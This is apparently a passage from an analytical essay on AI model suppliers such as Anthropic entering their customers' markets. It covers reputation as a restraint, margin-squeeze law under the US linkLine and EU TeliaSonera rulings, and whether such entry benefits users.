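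The remaining restraint is reputation, which works best when customers can see what a supplier has done and the supplier loses little by backing down. Anthropic quickly dropped the hidden limits on Fable. Keeping them would have lost it a lot of trust for little benefit. But after Dylan Field complained, Anthropic put Claude Design on its free plan and added slides and whiteboards, so the bad publicity didn't keep it out of Figma's market. Reputation may have more influence on how Anthropic enters a market, such as how much notice it gives, but The Information reports that it now gives some customers less notice, which suggests that even this influence is weak.

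### Competition law in the US and the EU

In what lawyers call a margin squeeze, a supplier that sells an input to a rival leaves too little room between the price of the input and the price of the supplier's own finished product. In the design example, a customer that pays $10 for tokens and $5 for support can't survive if the supplier sells its own tool for $14. American and European courts would treat this quite differently.

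The US Supreme Court decided the question in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* in 2009. Small internet providers leased lines from a telephone company that also sold internet service, and complained that it charged them too much and its own subscribers too little. The court held that a squeeze is not a separate offence. If the supplier has no duty under competition law to sell to its rivals, they can complain only that its retail price is predatory, meaning below its own cost and likely to pay off later through higher prices. The supplier in the example spends $10 to serve a user and charges $14, which is above its cost, so the customer would lose. US law rarely imposes a duty to sell, so a company like Windsurf would also find it hard to win a case over losing access.

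In the EU, a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal in itself. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2011 in *TeliaSonera*, a case about a Swedish telephone company, and didn't require proof that rivals couldn't do without the input. The usual test is whether the supplier's own retail business could make a profit if it had to pay the price the supplier charges rivals. In the example, the retail business would have $4 left after paying $10 for tokens but needs $5 for support and sales, so it fails the test. The customer would have a case if the squeeze could harm competition and the supplier had no good justification.

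But first the customer would have to show that the supplier is dominant in the market for models. A big share of coding tool sales would not be enough. EU courts generally presume that a company is dominant if it has held at least half of a market. Anthropic would point to competition from OpenAI, Google and the open-weight labs, and to all the customers who use several suppliers. Being able to switch protects customers, but it would also make dominance harder to prove.

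The law is also slow. The *TeliaSonera* judgment came eight years after the conduct had ended, and few startups could wait even four. European law might still make a dominant supplier more careful about pricing, but it wouldn't stop one from entering a customer's market with a better product at a price others can compete with.

### Better and cheaper tools for users

The best defence of entry is that it helps users. In the example, the customer's $20 price includes $5 of profit for the supplier and $5 for the customer. If the supplier sold directly at $15, it would earn as much per user as it did from the API, and the user would save $5. That saving comes entirely out of the customer's profit, which explains why users and software companies can see the same launch differently.

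Design offers some evidence of this. Someone who would never have bought a Figma seat can now make a prototype on Claude's free plan. Figma has given its customers more AI credits without raising prices, although Google's free tool and OpenAI's products also put pressure on it to offer more. Shoppers in Zhu and Liu's study benefited similarly from cheaper shipping. A supplier may also build a good product sooner than its customers would, because its designers and the people who train the model work at the same company.

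The defence depends on the competition lasting. Low prices help users less if they drive out the independent companies and the supplier then raises prices. Users would also lose the choice of models from several labs that Figma and Cursor can offer. That choice gives the labs a reason to keep improving their models and cutting prices.
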